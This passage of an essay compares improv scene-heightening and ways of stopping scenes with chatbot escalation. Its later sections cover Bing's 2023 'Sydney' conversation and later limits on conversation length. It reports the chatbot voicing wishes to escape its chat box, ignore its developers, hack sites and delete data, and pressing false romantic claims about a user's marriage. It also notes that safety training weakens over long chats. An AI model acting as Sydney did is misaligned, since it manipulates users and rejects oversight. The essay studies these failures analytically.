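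Holland treats a confession as a way out of a game that has stalled, but in the notes' exercise the confession is the game, so performers make it extreme and emotional, with calm stretches of base reality on either side. At the restaurant, the man could rest the game by confessing that he nearly cancelled tonight because he was nervous, or play it by confessing that he has never once beaten a waiter.

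Resting works best when the performers have a good deal to return to. Holland notes that if the base reality is thin, they will probably have to create or discover something. A couple with no names, no history and no food on the table can't talk about much besides wrestling. (A developer who reminds a chatbot mid-conversation of the character it is playing is attempting something loosely similar.)

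### The top of your intelligence

Improv teachers often tell students to play at the top of their intelligence, but they don't agree on what it means. In *Play to the Top of Your Intelligence*, Carrane (2014) says he has used the phrase in classes for more than twenty years and admits it sometimes confuses him. He takes it to mean making an honest choice instead of the obvious one, and not pretending not to know something you do. Beginners asked to dance in a scene tend to dance badly because they think that is funnier. Carrane remembers a Chicago group, Grime and Punishment, who would break into ballet and commit to it completely. None of them was a professional dancer, but after a couple of minutes he would start to think they were good.

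According to Carrane, Del Close believed that people get dumber when they walk on stage because fear pushes them towards broad and obvious choices. In *What Del Close Said About Playing To the Top of Your Intelligence*, Carrane (2025) relays a lesson on the subject remembered by Phil Lusardi, a former student of Close's. Lusardi took "playing to the top of your intelligence" to mean that performers should bring their own experience, curiosity and questions to the scene and commit to the truth without trying to be funny. He didn't think it had anything to do with being smarter than anyone else. Hines also ranks cleverness low. In *Will Hines, Jimmy Carrane answer your improv questions* (Hines and Carrane), he says the main skill is close to emotional intelligence, which includes reporting very honestly how your character feels.

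For the man in the restaurant, this means knowing, as most adults do, that waiters can get hurt, other diners will stare, and someone may call the police. He can still want to wrestle, but he can't act surprised when the manager comes over. His next move has to account for these consequences, so he might ask for a table with more room around it, or bring a liability form for the waiter to sign. A performer who ignored them could jump straight to wrestling the whole kitchen, and the audience would have less reason to believe the scene.

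Some performers use the phrase to mean playing the character as smart, which is a different thing. *A comedy lesson for new dads*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes how its writer, who hadn't been to medical school, often played doctors and got more and more laughs by asking for things like a "spine removal kit" in his most confident voice. This makes for a good surgeon on stage, but it wouldn't restrain a scene much, because a character can be confident and fluent about something completely wrong.

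### Good reasons for a scene nobody would defend

These methods help keep a scene believable, but the performers still have to decide what it should be about. For example, the man on the date won't accept food from anyone he couldn't beat in a fight. His partner asks why, and he says it's about respect. They rest the game and talk about the soup. Then he asks for a different waiter, an older man with a limp, because he wants to be sure of winning. The request follows from his belief, and it is more specific and more honest about his cowardice than anything he has said so far. A few moves later, the performers may be getting laughs by having someone humiliate a disabled man at work.

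Some performers would defend that scene as a portrait of a bully, and they might be right, but others would be ashamed of it afterward. Performers can't use the techniques to tell whether a scene is defensible or shameful, because the techniques work equally well in both. The handout has an exercise called Premise Lawyer, in which one player states a weird belief, such as that monkeys should replace all fifth-grade teachers, and the other explains why it is obviously reasonable. The exercise is useful practice in exploring, and a performer who gets good at it can find a reason for nearly anything, including things they would hate to hear themselves say.

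The usual advice on when to stop doesn't help much either. The handout advises performers to end a scene once they have made it as absurd as they can, which limits absurdity but doesn't address whether anyone would endorse the result. Hines thinks that performers who want a game without steering it have to accept "bad" behaviour, in themselves and in others, as part of the scene's reality. This is sensible advice for comedy, where most characters behave badly, but it means that a character's bad behaviour gives nobody a reason to stop.

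A clever reply can leave the subject of a scene unchanged. In Carrane's 2014 post, the improviser Katie Novotny says she had often struggled with male partners casting her as the girlfriend or "the slut". In one class, a man opened by saying he couldn't believe she had slept with Jason. She answered that Jason had slept with her. Novotny was delighted because she had made her character the high-status one, and Carrane calls the reply a perfect example of playing at the top of your intelligence. But the scene was still about whom she had slept with, the subject her partner had chosen.

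A scene can go wrong before there is any game to slow down. In Duke Magazine's *That painful silence when your joke falls flat*, a student improviser recalls a show for new first-years where the audience suggested "bomb". The student remembers that terrorism was the one thing to avoid, but opened with a reference to Al-Qaeda anyway. The audience was silent. No game had escalated, so the case is weak evidence about heightening, but it does show that a performer can know a limit and still cross it in the first line.

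In its advice on creative risk, The Second City tells people to have a valid reason for what they say and to be ready to debate those who disagree. Exploring also involves giving reasons, but they are the character's rather than the performer's. The man in the restaurant can always say why he wants to wrestle the older waiter, even if the performer playing him has no idea why he is making this joke in front of an audience.

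That is difficult to sort out in character. If the partner says "Please stop, this is horrible", the man will probably take it as part of the voice-of-reason role and answer with another reason. To be sure he understands, the performers need a prior agreement or a way to stop the scene from outside the story.

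## The church scene: stopping a game from outside the story

Michelle Gibson was a student at the Second City in Toronto when she and a male classmate had to start a scene in a church. She began alone, in a praying position. When her classmate joined in, they inched towards each other and embraced. Then Gibson turned her head away, and the teacher stopped the scene. In NOW Toronto's *Consent in comedy is no laughing matter*, she says that she had felt anxious but kept going, ignoring her body's signals. The teacher said that a scene should never compromise a performer's physical comfort.

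This was probably heightening by the three-part test. A reader could write down "two people at prayer keep getting closer" from the first few moves. Each later move was further from ordinary behaviour in a church, and each student answered the other's approach with another. Gibson doesn't say what the characters talked about, so the dialogue may have had a different game. The test doesn't cover whether the performers want to be doing the scene, and they can build on each other's moves well even if one of them hopes it will end.

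### How the rule to heighten produced the pressure

Gibson knew that performers can heighten a scene by getting closer. If they follow this as a rule, there is always a next step. Two people standing near each other can touch, then embrace. After the embrace, the obvious stronger move was a kiss. No step is much bigger than the one before, so it is hard to explain, even to oneself, why a particular step is too much. Stepping back might also have looked like denial, because the students had established that their characters were drawing together.

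They could have heightened the scene in other ways. If the characters had turned out to be at a funeral, the embrace would have become stranger without anyone moving. But a student has to think of this mid-scene, and improv teachers often tell students not to think. Erin Conway, general manager of the Second City Training Centre, told NOW Toronto that these instincts can get people in trouble. She wants teachers to retrain students to understand that they can't touch anyone without permission.

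Discomfort is also an unreliable sign of a problem in an improv class, where most people are nervous some of the time. The teacher Jay Sukow, speaking to Carrane, distinguished a student who is uncomfortable in front of people from one who keeps getting touched inappropriately. Those cases are easy to tell apart, but Gibson's was somewhere between them. Students learn to push through stage fright, and those who are good at it may also push through discomfort that signals a real problem.

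Her classmate may not have known that anything was wrong. Jocelyn Tiner, who founded the Dallas improv group The JIM Experiment, worries about this in BroadwayWorld's *Making DFW Improv Safe for All*. She thinks she may well have played scenes with people who pretended to be fine with them, and she would have no idea. Performers can usually read each other's faces, but someone trying hard to support a scene may be hiding the discomfort a partner needs to see.

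Objecting in character, as the voice of reason, might only have kept the game going. If Gibson had whispered that the priest was watching, her classmate could have whispered back that the priest had gone home.

### Settling limits beforehand

Performers can tell each other before a scene what they don't want to do. Lindsay Goldapp, managing director of Stomping Ground Comedy Theater in Dallas, planned to have groups do this early on, so that everyone would know the others' boundaries. Patti Stiles, an improv teacher in Melbourne, gives students some information even earlier, when they are choosing a workshop. Stiles, in *Levels of Intimacy and Scene content*, describes five levels of physical contact and subject matter:

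| Level | Examples of touch | Content comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High fives, linked arms, supportive hugs | Children's programmes, fairy tales |
| 2 | Handshakes, greeting hugs at a distance | *Star Wars*, *The Sound of Music* |
| 3 | Holding hands, dancing, a kiss on the cheek or lips | Jane Austen, Samuel Beckett |
| 4 | Passionate kissing, sitting on laps, fake slaps | Shakespeare, David Mamet |
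| 5 | Full body contact, nudity, stage combat with contact | *Reservoir Dogs*, *Game of Thrones* |

She reserves the top two levels for performers who know their own boundaries and are comfortable talking about them.

Every level includes some kind of hug, from supportive to intimate. Two students in a gentle workshop could therefore both expect a hug but disagree about which kind it was. Stiles warns that the levels can't guarantee what will happen, because nobody can predict a spontaneous moment, and that they don't replace anyone's consent.

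Hoopla's *Teaching Difficult Scenes Guide*, written for teachers of its public improv classes, has a similar gap. Hoopla allows students to embrace as long as everyone in the room is comfortable. Students can also ask a teacher to respect any further physical boundary. Under these rules, the embrace in the church would have been allowed if Gibson had been comfortable, but only she knew that she wasn't.

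Limits can make a scene less free, and Tiner says improvisers don't want to box themselves in because it inhibits creativity. Hoopla bars rape, sexual assault, sexual abuse and paedophilia from scenes in all its courses, but its teachers don't read out the list at the start because they think it would kill spontaneity. For example, if a scene set in a pub reaches one of these themes, the teacher restarts it from when the characters walked in and takes it in another direction. This keeps students relaxed, but they may learn about a limit only when a scene reaches it.

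Carrane (2018), in *Dealing with Taboo Topics in Improv Class*, disagrees with other improv teachers who ban subjects such as race or sex outright. He asks each class to agree on its own boundaries, partly because he doesn't want students to avoid deeper work for fear of what others will think.

The most thorough preparation leaves an improviser the least to improvise. In the Canadaland podcast episode *No, However…* (2018), the intimacy director Siobhan Richardson explains how she choreographs love scenes as if they were fights. This removes the guesswork, but performers who have rehearsed a kiss step by step are no longer improvising it.

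### Stopping a scene while it is running

Improvisers call it an edit when someone ends a scene from outside the story, for example by walking across the stage or cutting the lights. In a class, the teacher can call "scene". Hoopla tells its teachers they can do this before they know what to do next, and requires them to stop any scene that is building up to a kiss, even if both students seem happy to continue.

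Stopping a scene is less disruptive in a class than in a show, because students can try again and a paying audience would have less patience with a teacher who kept rewinding. In one of Hoopla's examples, an office worker asks a colleague from accounts for sex, and the colleague replies "Yes And!" The teacher can have them replay the moment with the colleague answering honestly that the request is inappropriate. The next scene might be a meeting with human resources where everyone watches the conversation on CCTV. This version keeps the unusual thing and develops it further.

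Goldapp also wanted classes to have a safe word, which any student could say to stop a scene that had crossed a boundary. She suggested that the word could be funny, and that whoever used it could choose whether to explain why. She was describing a plan for a theatre due to open in March 2018, so her account doesn't show whether students would use it. She saw the main obstacle as nobody in comedy wanting to be the one who ruins the fun.

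Gibson might not have said a safe word, because she was ignoring her own discomfort. Her teacher was watching from outside the scene and could see her turn her head, so she didn't need to say anything. But a teacher who was looking elsewhere would have missed it, so it's good to have a safe word as well.

Some competitive shows make stopping or punishing a player part of the entertainment. ComedySportz, which started in 1984, has two teams and a referee. Sports Illustrated's *These Games Are Strictly for Laughs* (1990) describes a match in San Jose where the referee penalised a player for a gratuitous remark about female anatomy. The player had to play on for two minutes with a shopping bag over his head, while the crowd howled in delight. ComedySportz's *The Match Experience* now lists an "Out of Bounds" foul for explicit or crass remarks. The referee can call it on audience members as well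 as players, and can invent other fouls to keep the match moving.

In Theatresports, a competitive format devised by Keith Johnstone, judges can send a player out of the action for two minutes with a basket on their head. The penalty is usually for being rude, crude or offensive outside the context of the scene. The International Theatresports Institute thinks it frees players from censoring themselves, because the audience will feel that someone has dealt with the offence.

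The bag and the basket barely disrupt the show because both are funny. But they are fairly weak protection, since the audience has already heard the remark and a player who likes attention may not mind two minutes of howling. The Theatresports rule also leaves room for an offensive line that suits the character, which is the kind a heightened scene is most likely to produce.

### Why edits limit escalation when nobody objects

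Most edits are made for reasons other than offence. In Theatresports, for example, a judge who finds a scene boring can sound a horn, and the players have to leave the stage. Johnstone made it easier to stop a scene over the years. At first a team had to leave only after a third unanimous warning from the judges, and later after a second. Eventually he let any judge end any scene without consulting the others. Some judges still hesitated, so improvisers sitting behind the audience got a button that flashes a red light at the judges' feet.

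The horn removes dull scenes, which are rarely the ones that escalate. Judges, lighting operators and team-mates can also end lively scenes early by bringing the lights down when they see a suitable moment. Johnstone says some players complain that the lights fade before people have lost interest, and he asks whether there could be a better time.

Suppose a teammate cuts the lights when the lawyer asks for his field of cows. If the scene continued, the lawyer would have to find something stronger than the cows, and then something stronger still. Instead, the next scene starts with a new base reality and a small unusual thing. The edit keeps the game from going too far without anyone disapproving of it, and it gives the performers a strong ending.

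A game can continue after an edit. In a Harold, the lawyer may return in a later round, and the performers can resume the game where they left it, with the cows. But the whole show usually ends within an hour, while a chatbot conversation can go on for weeks unless the user stops or the company limits its length.

Edits can also come too soon. Johnstone dislikes rules that end every scene after ninety seconds, because they cut off scenes that still have a lot of energy. He would rather players learn to end scenes themselves.

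Gibson's teacher had to stop the church scene earlier than a good editor would have. An edit timed for comedy tends to come at or just after the strongest moment, which here might have been the kiss, and that would have been too late to help Gibson much.

### Talking about it, reporting it and banning people

Performers can discuss a scene after it ends, without interrupting anyone. In his 2018 post, Carrane describes a student whose comment in a scene made him uncomfortable. He thought the student was inexperienced rather than malicious, so he waited until that series of scenes was over and let the class talk about it. The comedian James Gangl told NOW Toronto that he got more from talking to colleagues about specific incidents than from a consent workshop at Toronto's Bad Dog Theatre. A discussion takes some rehearsal time and can help with the next scene, but it happens only after the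 performer has been through the scene that prompted it.

A theatre can also collect reports from people who don't want to speak in front of the group. Bad Dog set up an anonymous online form for anyone who had experienced or witnessed harassment. It had been online for eight months when NOW Toronto wrote about it, and nobody had used it until the last six weeks. Some of the reports described events from several years before. Julie Dumais Osborne, the theatre's artistic director, said people need confidence that a report will lead to action. Performers also had reason to worry about their careers, because they often get bookings through personal connections.

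People who run a school or venue can remove someone from it. Hoopla may coach a student, move them to another course or ask them to leave. Gary Rideout Jr., co-owner of Toronto's Comedy Bar, has banned people who made others feel unsafe. He says he isn't a court, but he has to believe several people who tell the same story. A ban doesn't interrupt a scene, but it seriously affects the person banned, and a venue owner has fewer ways than a court to find out what happened.

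Sometimes the only option left is to remove a person from the session. Candace Meeks told People and Chairs (2016) about a drop-in session where she was the only woman. The instructor spoke to a man about his behaviour, but he carried on. Meeks would have warned him that he would have to leave if he continued.

### What it means to stand behind a scene

Performers stand behind a scene if they are willing to answer for it as themselves once they are out of character. They may refuse because of how someone touches them, what they have to play, or the message of the show as a whole. Each of these needs a different kind of permission.

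Touch is real whatever the story is. If two characters kiss, the actors kiss too, and each actor can refuse without giving a reason. Hoopla expects some students to argue that the bad guy they were playing would have hit the other man, or that a kiss felt right because their characters were on a date. Teachers should reply that the safety of the people in the room matters more than the reality of the scene.

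Content is more complicated because a performer can play a bigot without being one. Hoopla allows unpleasant characters and lets more experienced students explore sexism or racism with a teacher's help. For instance, if a student ends up playing a sexist man in a 1970s office, the teacher might cut to a pub where the man plays darts with three friends who see women differently. The performer can probably endorse that scene because the friends can answer the character.

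A scene is harder to defend when the stereotype is the game. Hoopla tells performers not to make the game "look at this funny sounding foreign person". Performers could easily heighten that game by making the accent thicker and the customs sillier, and each move would pass the three-part test while making the caricature worse. Mead, who writes an improv newsletter, goes further and thinks nothing core to a person's identity should be a punchline. He also believes art can tackle any subject, as long as the cast have worked out together how to handle it.

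A show can go badly with its audience even when no performer feels wronged by another. Rachel Dratch, later a cast member of *Saturday Night Live*, told Newcity Stage (2005) about a New Year's Eve performance for which someone in the audience suggested "AIDS". She called it a disaster and one of the worst shows of her career. She felt for the people who had spent their New Year's Eve hearing improvisers make up scenes about AIDS.

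The man who wants to wrestle the older waiter with a limp raises the same difficulty. Both actors could agree on every hold and enjoy the scene, yet still be inviting the audience to laugh at a disabled man. Their consent covers what they do to each other, but the whole company should decide whether to perform that joke.

### Seham's criticism, and the reply

Leaving such questions to the group assumes that everyone in it can speak up. Amy Seham, a theatre scholar and director, doubts this. Her *Whose Improv Is It Anyway?* (2001) describes Chicago improv as promising freedom and community while valuing agreement above all. Spolin had taught that group agreement includes the individual's right to choose, but Seham thinks performers have struggled to balance the two. In her view, successful improv comedy often depends on some performers being freer than others.

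A rule of agreement gives the most power to whoever speaks first, because the others have to accept what that person establishes. Seham observed that men started most scenes, so they also most often decided which roles everyone played. She found that women frequently ended up as girlfriends, wives and mothers.

In *How Do Funny Women “Do” Gender On Stage?*, Schorr Lesnick recounts a story she heard separately from two of the nine women she interviewed in Minnesota's Twin Cities. A friend of theirs, the only woman in a team of ten, walked into a scene as an assistant bringing papers to her boss. One of the men announced that his prostitute had arrived. She was hurt but wanted to support her team-mates, and Schorr Lesnick argues that the rule of agreement silenced her. Objecting would have risked disapproval from the other performers and the audience.

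The story is second-hand, and nine interviews can't show how common such scenes are, but the story does show how the rule can fail. The man broke the rule by ignoring the role she had given herself, yet only she had to keep following it.

In People and Chairs, one teacher suggests accepting the insult and becoming "the whore who steals the scene". This may rescue the performer's evening, but it also requires her to do extra work with a role she didn't choose and leaves the man free to do the same next week.

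Mead offers a better defence of stated limits, arguing that performers can play a love scene more boldly, and often more naturally, if everyone knows a kiss is not going to happen. The International Theatresports Institute similarly argues that judges let players take bigger risks, because someone else will get them off the stage if a scene fails. On this view, Gibson and her classmate could have played the attraction in the church with more conviction if both had known where it would stop.

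This seems right about kissing, which people can easily rule out in advance. It is less convincing about roles, since a woman can hardly list every part she would rather not play. The limits also come from the same group whose agreement Seham distrusts. If a class settles its boundaries by discussion, as Carrane recommends, a student who disagrees with the rest may find it as hard to say so there as on stage. *Yes, and, and no, although*, an article on actor training, adds that schools may assume students consent because they have paid to be there, and recommends dissolving power structures in the room so that students feel free to dissent.

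The most useful limits are therefore the ones that one person can set without persuading anyone else. A safe word works this way, and so does Hoopla's rule that a student can tell a teacher about a physical boundary, which everyone must then respect.

### How much evidence there is

The evidence for these practices is mostly performers' memories, interviews and theatres' own rules. It is good evidence that the problem exists and that teachers have thought about it, but poor evidence about which remedy works best, partly because people who run a theatre have an interest in believing in its rules.

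Academic work doesn't fill the gap. Büch (2022), in *Introduction: Spacing Whiteness in Improv*, complains that improvisers write most of the scholarship on improv and nearly always celebrate the form. He says that academics ignored Seham's book and that most white improvisers despised it. Büch is also an improviser, and he is arguing a case about racism in improv, so his summary isn't a neutral survey.

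No study seems to have compared groups that use safe words, content levels, fouls or debriefs with groups that don't. Counting complaints alone would be misleading. Bad Dog's form went six months without a report, but that didn't mean nothing had happened, and the later increase may have been a sign of trust. Mead's claim about bolder play would be easier to test. Researchers could ask the same performers to improvise love scenes with and without an agreed rule against kissing, and have audiences rate the scenes without knowing which ones had the rule.

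## Bing's shadow self, 2023: a role-play that escalated, and limits on conversation length

In February 2023, Microsoft let a limited group of people test a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours, and the newspaper published the transcript. By the end, the chatbot was insisting that he and his spouse didn't love each other.

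Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Roose admitted he had been trying to push Bing out of its comfort zone. He wasn't using it to search for anything.

### From the shadow self to declarations of love

According to *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023), the conversation began calmly. Roose and the chatbot discussed whether it would like to see images. It wrote that it wasn't stressed, though inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry". It had refused requests for jokes about religion and ethnicity because such jokes broke its rules. Search engines don't usually mention feelings, but at this point the chatbot was still polite and following its rules.

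Roose then asked the chatbot whether it had a shadow self, the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the repressed, hidden part of a person. The chatbot asked him not to judge it and wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and independent. It then wrote that it wanted to be alive and added a smiling devil emoji. It went on to list more wishes, including ignoring the Bing team, escaping the chat box and destroying whatever it wanted.

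Bing said it wanted to be human, partly because people have senses, travel and dream. It also listed destructive things it would do if it gave in to its shadow self, including hacking websites and deleting data. Then it accused Roose of manipulating it with questions that led it away from positive answers.

Later the chatbot told Roose that its name was really Sydney and that it wanted to be with him, a secret it claimed to have told nobody else. Sydney was the developers' code name for the project, so the secret was partly true. The chatbot then wrote that it loved Roose because he was the first person to listen or talk to it. That was false, and it had already told him about other people asking it for jokes.

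Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, reports more of how Roose's conversation with Bing continued. Roose wrote that he didn't understand and asked why Bing thought it had romantic feelings for him. It replied that he was the best person it had ever met. When he asked if it was love-bombing him (overwhelming him with affection to manipulate him), it denied this and wrote that it wanted to "love-learn" and "love-grow" with him.

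Roose changed the subject. He also pointed out that he was married and that the chatbot didn't know his name. It answered that he was married but not satisfied. When he replied that he was happily married, it told him that he and his spouse had just had a boring Valentine's Day. He changed the subject a few more times, but the chatbot came back to love every time. In its last message, it said it just wanted to love him and be loved by him, and added a tearful emoji.

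### Where the heightening stopped

The three-part test requires one pattern, moves that get stronger, and two parties who build on each other's moves. A reader could describe the pattern in the first few answers about the shadow self as "a search assistant confesses wishes it isn't supposed to have". The wish to be alive and the list of destructive acts both fit this pattern. The moves also get stronger, since hacking websites is more specific than being free and much further from what people expect of a search engine. The reasons for wanting to be human resemble exploring, because they explain a wish without making it more extreme.

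Roose contributed too, by suggesting the idea of a shadow self, and the chatbot added the details. Pringle quotes few of Roose's lines, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed after that, but this part of the conversation probably passes the test.

The declaration of love is harder to place. It doesn't fit the pattern "the assistant's hidden side is destructive", but neither do the earlier wishes to travel and to be alive. The looser description, that the assistant has wishes a search assistant shouldn't have, fits those early moves better and also covers being secretly in love with a user.

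After the chatbot declares its love, the pattern narrows to something like "a search engine loves a user and has an answer to every objection". Some answers are stronger than the ones before, as the chatbot moves from claims about its own feelings to claims about Roose's, then his marriage, and then an evening it had no information on. Other answers only repeat that he makes it feel happy, curious or alive.

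The third condition fails here. Roose wasn't performing, but his objections gave the chatbot something to answer, as a voice of reason's would, and his marriage gave it the most to work with. But he also kept trying to change the subject, and the chatbot returned to its own subject instead of building on any he offered.

The chatbot had also stopped marking what it wrote as imaginary. It described the destructive acts as things it would do if it gave in to its shadow self, but it declared its love without any such condition. Roose's question about a hidden side had reasonably invited it to make something up, but he hadn't asked for a romance, and he couldn't easily tell whether the chatbot was still answering his original question.

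Pringle's articles may make the escalation look steadier than it was, because they quote the most striking lines from two hours of typing and omit the number of messages between them. The order of events and the chatbot's returns to the subject of love are better supported, since The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* also describes it returning to its obsession with Roose after he tried to change the topic.

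### Microsoft's explanation

Other testers had received strange replies. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't designed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called this a very diplomatic way of putting it.

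Microsoft gave two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. The company thought most people wouldn't run into the tone problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Mollman reported that Microsoft's Kevin Scott made a similar point about Roose's conversation, saying that the further a user teases the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

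Reflected tone explains the shadow self fairly well, because Roose asked about something dark and got dark answers. But it doesn't explain why the chatbot said it loved him. Roose was baffled and kept turning it down, so a model that reflected his tone should have become less affectionate.

Confusion is a better explanation for that part. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that Bing sometimes couldn't distinguish between its own answers, search results and the user's questions. By the second hour, the context would have contained many declarations of love, and each new subject from Roose added only a line or two. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that chatbots respond with what is probable rather than what is true. After so many declarations, another may well have been the most probable reply. This explanation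 is plausible, but Microsoft's post doesn't describe any test of it.

### Five turns, then thirty

Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations on 17 February 2023, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's second post titled *The new Bing & Edge* set out the rules. Users could have five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted them to start a new topic, and they clicked a broom icon to clear the context. Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

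The cap met a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Five days after introducing the cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns a session and 60 a day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer chats back, and that its internal testing wouldn't typically have found such long and intricate sessions. It also added a counter showing users how many turns they had used.

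Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reports a further rise to 10 turns, and by the time of gHacks' article, Microsoft was testing an increase from 15 to 20. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reports that Microsoft's Jordi Ribas announced limits of 30 turns a session and 300 a day on 1 June 2023, which made the session limit six times what it had been less than four months earlier.

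By June the cap was 30 turns, twice the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so the company must have been relying mostly on other measures. One was a system of tags that helped the model track who had said what. Another let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. Microsoft's posts about the cap don't report how often Bing gave strange replies before and after it. Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell how much the cap had helped, because the company was changing several things at once.

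### Comparing the cap with an edit

An improviser who cuts the lights when the lawyer asks for his cows ends the scene at a strong moment. Gibson's teacher stopped the church scene because she had turned her head away. A cap on conversation length only counts turns, regardless of what anyone has written. It would interrupt someone on their sixth question about a tax form but allow an alarming reply on the second turn.

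One advantage of counting turns is that nobody has to notice that a conversation is going wrong or spoil the fun by objecting. Clearing the context also removes more than an edit on stage can, because performers remember the last scene. When a Bing user clicked the broom icon, the model lost everything the two had established.

The original cap of five turns would probably have prevented Roose's love story, since five turns would hardly have been enough for the images, the rules, the shadow self and the secret name. But a cap that low also prevents most other things people want long conversations for, such as language lessons and ordinary role-play.

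Microsoft later raised the limit from 20 turns to 30 and told users that they could continue conversations that had reached the old limit. A role-play that the limit had cut off could therefore resume where it had stopped.

### Reminders, endings and laws since 2025

Later limits mostly leave the length of a conversation to the user. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced break reminders on 4 August. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that two versions of its Claude chatbot could end some conversations. AI News' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* describes what users can do afterwards.

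Governments have acted too. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and China's rules on human-like AI services followed in July. The Chinese time limit in the table comes from the draft that regulators published in December 2025.

| Limit | What triggers it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's cap | A fixed number of turns | The user can start a new session but can't extend the old one |
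| ChatGPT's break reminder | A "long session", of unstated length | The user, by clicking "Keep chatting" |
| Claude ending a conversation | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | The thread stays locked, but the user can start another or branch off from an earlier message |
| SB 243's break reminder | Every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | The user, by carrying on |
| China's draft reminder | Two hours of continuous use | The user, by carrying on |

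A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change the context, so a user who clicks "Keep chatting" goes back to the same story with the same model. A reminder can also come too late. Roose's whole conversation lasted two hours, so a child having the same conversation under the Californian rule would have finished it before the first reminder.

Claude's ability to end a conversation depends on content, which makes it more like an edit. But it responds to the user's behaviour, and Anthropic developed it mainly in case AI systems have welfare that abusive conversations could harm. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes it as a last resort after several refusals, though users can also ask for it. The reporter tried to trigger it, but Claude continued the conversation.

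Roose was trying to change the subject, and the chatbot kept going, so a feature that detects abusive users wouldn't have helped him. A model that is behaving badly may also be bad at deciding when to stop. The Washington Post describes a 2023 conversation that Bing ended abruptly after a reporter called it Sydney, which seems a much weaker reason to stop than anything in Roose's two-hour conversation.

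### When safeguards weaken

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a more serious problem with long conversations. OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

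Microsoft had described a model that lost track of the question, while OpenAI was describing one that might understand the question but answer it less safely than it would have at the start. The same request could get a safe reply on the third message and an unsafe one on the three-hundredth, even if no game had developed in between.

The post also gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive all day and night. OpenAI admitted that the model might take this as play and, by "curiously exploring", subtly reinforce the belief. Asking an invincible driver how he discovered his powers would be a good way to slow the game down in an improv scene, but it could be dangerous with a sleepless person who has car keys. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that going without sleep is dangerous and to recommend rest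 first.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI built a set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm for *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), choosing real-world scenarios in which its models were more likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in these conversations.

OpenAI also tested more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. An automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. These conversations are closer to Roose's situation, but the roles are reversed because the user may be the one becoming too attached.

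A later OpenAI post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The post doesn't give the rates before the change, so readers can't work out how often the model still fails.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. Clinicians also compared replies from different models for the October post, but pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures are still useful evidence that developers can make a model behave better late in a conversation. They show much less about limits on length, because they measure what the model wrote, not whether a reminder persuaded anyone to stop. They also don't cover a story that grows stranger without any sign of danger, as Roose's did.

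A company could test its reminders fairly easily by showing them to some users after one hour and to others after three. It could then compare how many people in each group stopped and whether the conversations that continued became more extreme.

### Starting again, and what a chatbot remembers

One objection to limiting conversation length is that users can start again. With Bing's limits of five turns a session and 50 a day, a user could have had ten full conversations in a row. They could also have pasted a summary of each conversation into the next and carried on.

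A cap on conversation length helps most when the chatbot is pushing the story along and the user wants it to stop. Roose had been trying to change the subject, and clearing the context would have done that for him. The cap helps least when the user wants to keep the story going, since someone who enjoyed the romance with Sydney could have rebuilt it in a message or two.

Claude lets a user branch a conversation from a point before it went wrong, much as Hoopla's students go back when a teacher restarts a scene. But nobody makes the user take a different direction the second time.

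Memory makes a restart less effective. Bing's broom button worked because the model kept nothing from the old session, but ChatGPT can now refer to earlier conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that this makes it harder to keep safeguards consistent. If the saved memory includes the chatbot's secret name and its declared love for the user, a new chat may begin roughly where the last one ended. OpenAI planned to let parents switch off memory for their teenagers, which would at least give someone other than the user control over it.

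But forgetting can also be dangerous, because a person might mention suicide in one chat and then, in the next, ask a question that looks harmless by itself. In its May 2026 post, OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries were associated with a 39% improvement in safe responses for suicide and self-harm, and 52% for harm to others.

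That seems a sensible compromise, because it can keep the warning even if the story is lost. For now the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't include a romance with Sydney.

### When an ending could do harm

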